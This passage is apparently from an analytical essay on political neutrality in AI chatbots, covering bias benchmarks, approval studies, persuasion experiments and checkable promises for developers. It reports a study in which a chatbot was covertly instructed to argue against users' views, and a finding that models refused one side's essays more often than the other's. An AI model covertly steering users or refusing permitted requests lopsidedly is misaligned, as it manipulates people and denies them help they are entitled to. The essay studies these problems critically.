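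### The answer on taxing the wealthy

OpenAI's approved reply to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" has seven sentences. The first three make the case for higher taxes, the next three make the case against, and the last is about the decision in general.

| Claim | Whose voice | Hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes bring in significant revenue for public services | The assistant's | "can" |
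| Governments improve people's lives with the money | The assistant's | "can", if they allocate it "effectively" |
| Higher taxes are fairer, since the wealthy can afford to contribute more | "Some proponents" | "believe", "typically" |
| Higher taxes have unintended economic consequences | The assistant's | "may" |
| They discourage investment, growth and risk-taking | "Opponents" | "suggest", "could" |
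| They drive wealth abroad and harm the economy | The assistant's | "may", "potentially" |
| Setting tax rates means balancing revenue, economic impact and values | The assistant's | None |

This answer is fair by simple counts. Each side gets two sentences in the assistant's own voice and one attributed sentence. The case for higher taxes takes 54 words and the case against takes 64. The revenue claim gets better treatment than the investment claim, but the assistant also says in its own voice that capital flight is possible, unless readers take that sentence as part of what opponents suggest.

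The hedges slightly favour higher taxes. "Can" describes what a policy is able to do, while "may" and "could" express doubt about whether something will happen. The word "effectively" in the second sentence also makes its claim hard to dispute, since money that a government spends effectively will improve lives almost by definition. The passage omits the possibility that a government might waste the money. But the sixth sentence uses "tax burdens", a phrase that opponents of taxes tend to prefer.

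The selection of arguments is less balanced than the wording. The answer gives supporters a moral argument about fairness as well as economic arguments, but it gives opponents only economic ones. Many opponents think that people are entitled to keep what they earn, and would still think so if higher taxes did the economy no harm. OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments for each position, and the answer omits the strongest one for these opponents. Counting words or attributions would not reveal this omission.

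The answer doesn't clearly follow the proportionality rule either. Polls have generally found that around six in ten Americans want higher taxes on the rich. If space were divided by public acceptance, their side should get about 60 percent, but it gets 46 percent of the first six sentences. If wording depends on evidence, the revenue claim deserves its confident wording, since few economists doubt that a moderate increase from current American rates would raise money. The evidence is weaker for the claim about people moving their wealth. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young, Varner et al., 2016) used tax records to show that 2.4 percent of American millionaires moved to another state in a typical year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. This doesn't refute the claim, because moving money abroad is easier than moving house, but it is a reason for the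 assistant not to state that claim in its own voice while attributing the claim about investment to others.

To give a better answer, the model would first ask which tax the user means, or pick one. It could then state in its own voice that a higher top rate of income tax would raise revenue, though less than simple arithmetic implies, because some people would work less or shelter their income. It could add that economists disagree about how much growth would suffer, and give each side's moral argument in a sentence. This answer would be about as long as OpenAI's version.

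### What a chatbot lacks

An encyclopedia that follows due weight still makes value judgments, but defenders of the policy can say that it moves them into a public procedure, where people can see who made each one and argue about it. The Signpost (2024) points out that Wikipedia logs every edit and sanction to the second, along with the discussions behind them, and that people can challenge administrators' actions on a public noticeboard. The Gaza dispute is decent evidence for this defence, because anyone can read why the editor who closed the 2024 discussion discarded an argument, and because the site's co-founder lost to anonymous volunteers.

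In practice, not everyone can contest what Wikipedia says. Editing articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has made 500 edits. Long disputes also take far more free time than most people have, and the volunteers who have that time aren't representative of the public. Some also cheat. In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a kind of elected court, banned eight editors from the topic for their conduct, six of them broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. A public procedure can produce a slanted result, but it leaves a record that critics can use to show what went wrong.

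Chatbots have very little of Wikipedia's public process for questioning what an article includes. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as part of a "clear public framework", and people can compare its editions, as they can with Wikipedia's policies. But they can't see how the model applied the policy to a particular question. Each user gets a newly written answer in private, so there is no single text to object to and no edit history showing that last month's answer was different. There is also no talk page where users can ask why the model left out the Seattle hours, and no editor who has to close the discussion and give reasons. Persuading the model that it was wrong usually doesn't change the answers other users get.

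Grokipedia is somewhere in between. It has fixed public articles, and at launch it showed a log of the changes Grok had made to articles adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, but according to Koch and Posztos nobody has reviewed them since around April 2026. By March, AI systems had cited the site about 356,000 times.

Chatbots have an advantage over an encyclopedia because a reader can ask who disagrees with a sentence and get an answer within seconds. But few people will ask about a sentence that reads as settled fact. Semafor notes that chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia, so a chatbot may well repeat the opening of the Gaza article without telling the user that it resulted from two years of argument.

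## What tests of neutrality have found and what they leave out

Because chatbots answer in private and leave no edit history, people who want to know whether a model is neutral have to question it themselves and judge the replies. Developers and academics now do this with hundreds or thousands of questions at a time. Most compare a model's answers with each other or ask people with opposing views to rate them. Only a few examine the facts and words the answers rely on.

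### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from two opposing political perspectives, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a case for the Republicans'. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three criteria:

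- Even-handedness: the two answers should be similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: an answer should acknowledge the other side's arguments.
- Refusals: the model should not decline to help.

Anthropic's test mostly measures neutrality of procedure, and most of the models did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, the two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 without one, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect the instructions.

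Those models are now out of date, but newer Claude models have scored about the same. In April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that they perform similarly to earlier Claude models on bias and integrity. Scores this high leave little room for the test to distinguish between good models.

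Scores for opposing perspectives were far lower. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, acknowledging the other side in only 46 percent of its answers. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments. But a model can score well for even-handedness by giving each side an equally one-sided answer.

The results also depend on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the answers, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The model graders are consistent with each other, but they could still make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified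 19.2 percent of "Far Left" content but only 2.0 percent of "Far Right" content.

Graders can also disagree about what even-handedness is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's results most. Two graders would disagree about such a pair if one judged tone and the other judged whether both requests got equal help.

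OpenAI's test covers a wider range of faults. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

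- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced objectivity the most. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

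OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis of American conversations with Claude in which about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share was similar for ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than one political response in 500 was biased (0.01 / 5.75 ≈ 1/575). That is still a low rate, but it includes only responses that the grader classified as biased.

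OpenAI acknowledges that bias can appear in what an answer emphasises or leaves out "even when individual facts are correct", and its fourth fault is meant to cover this. But OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. When a model looks up what happened after a minimum-wage increase, those systems determine which studies it reads.

### Slant as readers see it

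Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. They showed the answers in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

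*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly every model's answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, seemed the second most slanted. When a model was told to be neutral, people saw its answers as less slanted and said they trusted them more.

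Under this approach, an answer is neutral if readers can't tell which side it favours. Readers can notice some omissions that a list of faults might not cover. For example, one of Alibaba's models produced a case for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated the answer as left-leaning.

Readers can also see slant in a plain statement of fact. Hall told Harrison that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. He suspected that the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might seem biased. He and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. The 30 questions in their study were mostly about values, so it doesn't show how people would react to a factual statement such as "the increase cost few jobs".

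### Equal approval from opposing sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as the one that wins the highest equal approval from people on opposing sides. Absence of slant is not enough to meet this definition, because a refusal may show no slant and still please nobody.

Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be their approval of an answer y, each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

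y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The definition needs the frontier to rule out answers that everyone hates equally. It also needs the gap to rule out answers that delight one side and insult the other. Such an answer could still be on the frontier, because any change that placated the second side might lower the first side's approval.

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue, they took ten questions from posts on the discussion site Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected default answers to each question from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

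The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue instead of by party, which matters because opinions on issues such as labor unions and the death penalty only loosely follow the liberal-conservative divide. The table gives average approval across all 20 issues and how often each kind of answer came closest to the definition of neutrality.

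| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Most neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
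| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's results show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides liked its default answers almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more. The default answers were on the frontier for only 5 percent of the issues, compared with 85 percent for the balanced ones.

People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side. Approval among people on the conservative side was 0.74 for an answer that took their side and 0.68 for the balanced one. On the liberal side, it was 0.75 and 0.69, so both groups' approval was about 8 percent lower for the balanced answer. Agreement that the answer was "fair" was lower by no more than 2 percent. This is good news for developers who worry that users will leave for a chatbot that agrees with them.

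Abortion was an exception. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when they got the balanced answer instead of one on their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included, and some comments support this. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". The researchers rule out bias in the balanced answers because each side got a paragraph, but a paragraph can still present a case in words that its supporters wouldn't choose. Using the word "fetus" in the paragraph against abortion, for example, would probably lower conservatives' approval.

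Equal approval also requires someone to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer with room for k positions should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. An answer with room for four positions would then have to include a view shared by a quarter of the public, no matter how few experts hold it. The rule would therefore admit popular factual errors as well as moral positions.

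Stray and colleagues deliberately avoided that problem by choosing issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing, for later work. They expect their standard to encourage accuracy because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

The hypothesis is plausible for errors that readers can spot. One participant who liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." The participant may well have learned something true, but people can't check a claim against knowledge they don't have. This participant would have liked the answer much the same if it had exaggerated the harm.

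Different measures can give conflicting results about which way a model leans. GPT 5.4's default answers had the strongest liberal lean in the approval study. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models voted on 1,221 pieces of legislation while pretending to be members of the House of Representatives, and GPT 5.4 was among the most conservative-leaning. Voting in character is a different task from answering a user's question, so both results could be right, but neither shows whether the model's facts are slanted.

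### Slants that disappear in a comparison

Suppose a user who sounds liberal and one who sounds conservative both ask what the last minimum-wage increase did, and a model answers both that it "eliminated few jobs". The model will get full marks on a test that checks whether it treats the two users the same. But if the evidence supports only "probably eliminated few jobs", both answers are slanted in the same way.

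We can write the first answer's slant toward supporters as c + d₁ and the second's as c + d₂, where c is the slant that they share. Comparing the answers gives

(c + d₁) − (c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂.

The shared slant cancels out, however large it is. Running the test on thousands of questions doesn't help, because c cancels out each time.

When a test asks for essays on opposite sides, a model that assumes in both that few jobs were lost has to leave one of the main arguments out of its essay against the increase. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of the evidence, so it might detect that this essay is weaker. But the essay would also be weaker if the claim about jobs were well established and the model reported it accurately. Distinguishing these cases requires information about what the studies found, which the grader can't get by comparing the essays. Padding the weaker essay with arguments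 about freedom and small businesses could also hide the difference by making the two seem equally strong.

The effect of categories is even easier to miss. If a model uses the official poverty measure in essays for and against the 2021 child tax credit, it can't report in either essay that the credit reduced poverty, because the measure doesn't count tax credits. A grader who also considers that measure normal would see nothing wrong.

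OpenAI grades each answer on its own instead of comparing two answers from the same model. But the company used its own reference answers to check the grader. If those answers contain a questionable premise, the grader may well treat the premise as normal.

### Measuring evaluation in descriptions

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues came closer to testing how models report facts. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they gave each model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The requests for descriptions did not ask for an opinion, so any evaluation in them came from the facts and words the model had chosen.

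The evaluations varied with the model's maker and the language of the request. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models generally rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more positively. A single dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for about 55 percent of the variation between models and languages.

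These models date from 2024, so the particular rankings are out of date, but the method is still useful. Its main weakness is that each model rated its own output. A model that favors a leader might rate its own praise as neutral, which would hide some of the slant. The researchers also declined to say which models were more neutral, and a difference in tone can't show that, because an accurate description of a dictator who killed thousands of people should sound more negative than one of a human rights activist.

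*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared each model's supposedly neutral text on a topic with the texts the same model wrote for each side, and measured where the neutral text fell between them. The neutral text's position shifted when the language of the prompt changed. Models also refused to write the case against a position 2.86 times as often as the case for it. This comparison doesn't require an outsider to define the centre, but if the texts for both sides share a false premise, the centre will include it too.

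A user's wording can also change the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested seven open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on matched questions that used different contested terms, such as "unborn child" and "fetus". Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 24.0 percent of the multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 percent of the pairs with written answers, though the second figure ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on who judged the answers. Loaded premises also shifted all seven models' answers. So a model that borrows its user's vocabulary may give people on opposite sides different accounts of the same issue, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

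Models can also remove a slant that a summary should keep. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise news, sometimes faithfully and sometimes from the left, the centre or the right. The summaries tended to shift toward the centre, though Grok 4 expressed an ideology far more readily than the other models. If an article argues for abolishing the minimum wage, its summary should tell readers so, even though a centrist summary may sound more neutral.

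All of these studies measure the combined result of several choices. A description of Snowden as a "whistleblower" who exposed illegal surveillance involves a loaded word, a legal category, a confident assertion and a decision about what to mention first. If the description is rated "positive", a developer can't tell from the rating which of these choices made it so, and would need to know that to fix it.

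### Whether a slight slant changes minds

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers kept the GPT-4o summaries factually accurate but varied their framing, using the model's default for some and a deliberately liberal or conservative framing for others. Afterwards, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

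| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

GPT-4o's default summaries, written without any instruction to persuade, moved opinion by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia, or 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary). The effect is small, and it was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Because Wikipedia's article may itself be slanted, the experiment can't establish which summary was closer to neutral.

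People seem easier to persuade when they have no firm opinion. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The chatbots had made the reviews sound more positive. Few people have a settled view of a product they have just heard of, so the result probably overstates how much a similar slant would affect their political views.

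The largest test of subtle slant found very little effect. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the subtle slant shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the persuasive conversation shifted them by 21.

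One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the first group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did see the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about a household budget is probably easy to ignore.

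Slanted facts reach people differently, because someone who asks what a minimum-wage increase did has already raised the subject and wants to know the answer. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a more positive one. The positive account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues measured, although Velez and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be positive.

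A reasonable guess is that a slanted answer to a direct question moves the average reader by around 0.15 standard deviations, and that slanted remarks at other times move them much less. Even the larger effect wouldn't change most people's minds, but it could matter if one model gave millions of people the same slant, because the errors would all be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

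Readers may also be less likely to notice a slant in the facts, though none of these experiments tested this directly. People whose chatbot kept bringing up basic income rated it as slightly more biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were less inclined to keep using it. But "The increase cost few jobs" is an ordinary answer to the question, so nothing about it would make a reader suspicious.

### An experiment to separate the four choices

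Researchers could find out which choices matter by changing them one at a time. They could start with the imaginary state in the teenage-employment example, where a minimum-wage increase eliminated 800 teenagers' jobs among a million workers. They could add that the increase also raised pay for 60,000 workers and restaurant prices by 1 percent, and that there is an 80 percent chance it reduced poverty and an 80 percent chance it led some restaurants to close. Because the state is invented, participants would have no prior knowledge of it and would not leave with false beliefs about a real place.

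The researchers would then write a short answer in which each of the four choices has two versions:

| Choice | Version that helps supporters | Version that helps opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "It reduced poverty. It may have led some restaurants to close." | "It may have reduced poverty. It led some restaurants to close." |
| Word | "pay raise" | "wage mandate" |
| Category | "Employment fell by 0.08 percent." | "Teenage employment fell by 2 percent." |
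| Emphasis | The answer goes on to mention the 60,000 workers | The answer goes on to mention restaurant prices |

Both threshold versions list the claims in the same order, because changing the order would also change the emphasis. Each version states one 80 percent claim as fact and hedges the other, which breaks the rule of using the same threshold for both sides.

Combining the versions in every possible way produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 answers. Each participant would read one, chosen at random. To measure the effect of word choice, the researchers would compare everyone who read "pay raise" with everyone who read "wage mandate". The other three choices would be evenly mixed in both groups, so they wouldn't distort the comparison. The researchers could regroup the same participants to measure the effects of threshold, category and emphasis.

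The liberal and conservative summaries in the experiment by Shu and colleagues left readers about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the four choices contributed equally to a gap of that size, each would account for about 0.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5 percent level, each half of the comparison needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people,

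or roughly 3,100 in total. That is fewer than half as many people as took part in the approval study. The choices may also reinforce each other, as when a confident claim has more effect because a sympathetic fact follows it. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many people.

Participants would state their view of the minimum wage before and after reading the answer. They would also estimate how many jobs the increase eliminated and say whether the answer was fair. Approval tests can already detect a choice that changes people's views and makes one side call the answer unfair. If a choice changes people's views while both sides still call the answer fair, developers can't rely on approval and will have to check that choice against a written rule. The choice of category seems most likely to change views this way, since a reader who sees only the figure for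 teenagers can't know how small the overall figure is.

The researchers would also need to know how often models make each choice. They could give current models the same findings, ask what the increase did, and count how often each version appears. Let β be the average difference in readers' views between the two versions, and p the probability that a model gives the supporters' version. Compared with an even mix of the two versions, the model's answers would move readers toward the supporters by an average of β × (p − ½). If β is 0.1 standard deviations and p is 0.8, the shift is 0.03 standard deviations.

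## What developers can honestly promise

A developer that knew how far each choice moved its readers would still have to decide what to promise them. In its March 2026 post on the Model Spec, OpenAI proposes a sensible standard for a rule, which is that one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic request that a second reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking the rule, apart from judgment calls at the margins. Most of the clauses on neutrality don't meet that standard yet, but nearly all of them could.

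### The clauses one at a time

All the clauses in the table come from OpenAI except "neutral terminology where possible", which is Anthropic's.

| Clause | Kind of neutrality | Verdict | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based facts | Procedure | Coherent but incomplete | An assertion threshold and a public policy on sources |
| No subjective terms | Procedure | Incoherent if taken literally | A list of disputed terms and their replacements |
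| Neutral terminology "where possible" | Procedure | Coherent, but nobody could show a breach | A stated fallback for terms that have no neutral substitute |
| Proportionate attention | Procedure | Incoherent when acceptance and evidence conflict | Separate rules for factual and moral claims, and a named public |
| No agenda | Aim | Coherent | Access to the developer's instructions and training guidance |
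| Clear answers on fundamental rights | None, since it is an exception to neutrality | Coherent as an exception | A closed list of violations |

None of the clauses is coherent as a promise about effect, because a model that follows any of them will sometimes help one side.

The clause on evidence requires the model to emphasise the best-supported position but doesn't specify how strong the support must be before the model can state that position as fact. Suppose the evidence gives a 45 percent chance that a minimum-wage increase eliminated few jobs, a 35 percent chance that it eliminated many, and a 20 percent chance that employment rose. "Few jobs" is the best-supported position, but it is more likely to be false than true. A model that stated it as fact and a model that reported all three possibilities would both have emphasised the best-supported position, so a critic couldn't show that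 either broke the rule. If the developer published a threshold of 90 percent, the first model would clearly violate it.

Taken literally, the ban on subjective terms rules out the word "massacre" in OpenAI's own approved answer on Tiananmen Square. OpenAI could reply that an accurate word isn't subjective, but it would then need a way to tell accurate evaluations from subjective ones. The exception for quotations would also let a model quote opponents who call the minimum wage "job-killing", but never supporters who call low pay "exploitation", without breaking the rule in any answer. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the model to quote loaded language from both sides or from neither.

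The qualifier "where possible" lets Anthropic defend any loaded word by saying that no neutral one was available. Anthropic could instead list the terms it thinks have no neutral substitute and say what Claude will do with each, such as give both names or use the user's term. It would then break its promise if Claude used a loaded word that wasn't on the list and a critic could offer a neutral replacement that loses no information.

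To fix the clause on proportionate attention, OpenAI would have to weigh factual claims by evidence and moral positions by public acceptance, say which public it means, and allow some tolerance. If 60 percent of that public want higher taxes on the wealthy, a tolerance of 15 points would allow their side between 45 and 75 percent of the words. The approved answer on taxes gives their side 46 percent, so it would just pass, even though it leaves out the opponents' moral argument. OpenAI would therefore also need to ask people on each side whether an answer includes their main reason.

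A promise to have no agenda is probably the easiest to keep, because the developer only has to refrain from pushing one. It is hard to check from answers alone, since a model may lean to one side by accident. Standing instructions and training guidelines are better evidence of what a developer intended. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic tells Claude that it may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. A developer can apply the same test to itself by publishing its instructions on political topics.

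Experiments can also detect hidden steering. Velez and colleagues let people use their chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to a version with covert instructions. Those instructions caused only a very small shift, but the experiment could detect it. An auditor could compare a developer's default model with a version whose instructions outsiders had inspected. A difference would show that something was influencing people, though not that anyone had intended it.

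In its clause on rights, OpenAI deliberately takes a side against genocide and slavery, as it should. It is harder to decide which other rights to treat as fundamental. The UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids slavery and torture, but it also gives workers a right to pay that ensures "an existence worthy of human dignity". If OpenAI counted every right in the declaration as fundamental, its model might have to support a higher minimum wage. If it counts only some of them, it should publish which ones. Readers could then see that the model's reticence about abortion or the death penalty results from OpenAI's choice of rights, and dispute that choice.

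### What OpenAI has conceded

OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its economic proposals on 13 January 2025, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy* (2025) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said in an interview the Friday before that OpenAI tries to make its systems neutral, "but there's a subjective nature to that". He also compared AI to Spotify, where people choose the music they want to hear.

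The phrase was a poor promise, whatever OpenAI's reason for dropping it. "Unbiased" could refer to the company's aims, its procedures or the effects of its answers, and a reader who took it to mean effects would have expected something OpenAI couldn't deliver. Lehane's version is more candid, but it contains nothing a critic could check.

OpenAI goes further in its March 2026 post, which calls decisions about what is "helpful and safe" "inherently value-laden". It argues that a model with no other rule would make these decisions itself, for example about which content to refuse to provide, and people would have no way to debate them.

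The same reasoning applies to facts. A developer that decides how sure its model must be before telling a voter that a policy "cost few jobs" is deciding what is helpful and safe. A more intelligent model could estimate the probability better, but someone would still have to weigh false reassurance against needless caution. OpenAI has therefore already accepted a premise that implies developers can't honestly promise value-free facts.

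### Promises no developer can keep

A developer can't promise that the facts its model reports are free of value judgments, because it has to choose thresholds and definitions, and people with different values would sometimes choose differently. Nor can it always keep a more modest promise to use only values that both sides share. For example, people with different values disagree about whether the poverty line should rise with other people's spending, and reporting a single poverty rate means choosing one answer. A developer can promise to tell readers when a figure depends on such a dispute.

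A developer also can't promise neutrality of effect, since accurate answers change minds. It could promise to measure the effect, for example by publishing every year how far its model's default answers shifted opinion on ten named topics. The results would be useful, but a shift wouldn't prove that anything was wrong with the answers.

### Promises that critics can check

Developers can keep the following six promises, and outsiders can check them:

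- One assertion threshold for every side. An auditor can give the model invented evidence in which a claim has a stated probability, then raise the probability until the model stops hedging. If the model states supporters' claims as fact from 80 percent and opponents' claims only from 95, the developer has broken its promise.
- Published rules for disputed terms. Anyone can collect a few thousand answers and search them for the listed words.
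- Named default definitions. The developer announces in advance which poverty measure or count of mass shootings the model will use, and the model names it beside the number. A number without a definition is a breach.
- A public source policy. It should cover the search systems that choose pages as well as the model that reads them. An auditor can reverse the finding of an invented study, leave its methods unchanged, and see whether the model trusts it less.
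- Outside audits. People who don't work for the developer write the questions, keep them secret until the test, and publish the failures.
- A record of changes. Each entry gives the date, the reason, and the name of any outside organisation that asked for the change.

OpenAI has done part of this. It publishes each edition of its Model Spec, and in March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. But the company wrote both the rules and the test, and its scores depend on which edition of the rules it uses. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that the company's models followed the document much better than its best system of the previous May, and that policy changes might explain some of the improvement. A developer can raise its score by rewriting a rule to match what its model already does,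 so auditors should test each model against both the rules in force when it was released and the latest ones.

Because models answer partly at random, developers should promise a rate of compliance. "Always" would make one bad answer in a million a breach. Suppose a developer promises that the rates for claims that help supporters and claims that help opponents will differ by no more than 3 percentage points. If the true rate is 95 percent for both and an auditor tests n answers for each side, the standard error of the difference is

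√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / n).

With 100 answers for each side, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 6 points (1.96 standard errors), so the audit couldn't show much. With 1,000, that margin falls to about 2 points, so a gap well above 3 would be real evidence of a breach.

Developers also have to say which products each promise covers. OpenAI makes its strictest commitments only for its own consumer products, and Anthropic lets business customers turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for practising debates. These exceptions are reasonable, but someone using another company's app built on the model may assume the developer's promise still applies.

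Anthropic would probably resist some of these rules because it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It worries that training a model on a narrow rule can have broad effects on its character. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the user's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A model that must always attach a probability might learn something similar.

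But Anthropic also says rules are better in some cases, such as when individual judgment may not be robust enough and when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Political questions seem to meet both conditions. Anthropic tries to explain the rules it imposes, and it could explain rules about political questions too.

### Promises to a particular public

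Some promises, most clearly equal approval, make sense only for a named group of people. A developer could promise that American adults on each side of 20 listed issues will give its answers an average approval of at least 0.65, with no more than 0.05 between the two sides. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, GPT's balanced answers would have passed this test on their overall averages. Its default answers would have failed because the gap between the sides was too large, and Grok's would have failed because approval was too low on both sides.

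The promise would be of almost no use to a user in Poland or Japan. An answer on gun control that satisfies both American camps may present a position as mainstream when hardly anyone in Japan holds it. Opinion also changes over time, so developers should include the date of the survey. They should also state that approval measures whether readers think an answer is fair, since both sides may approve of an answer that contains an error.

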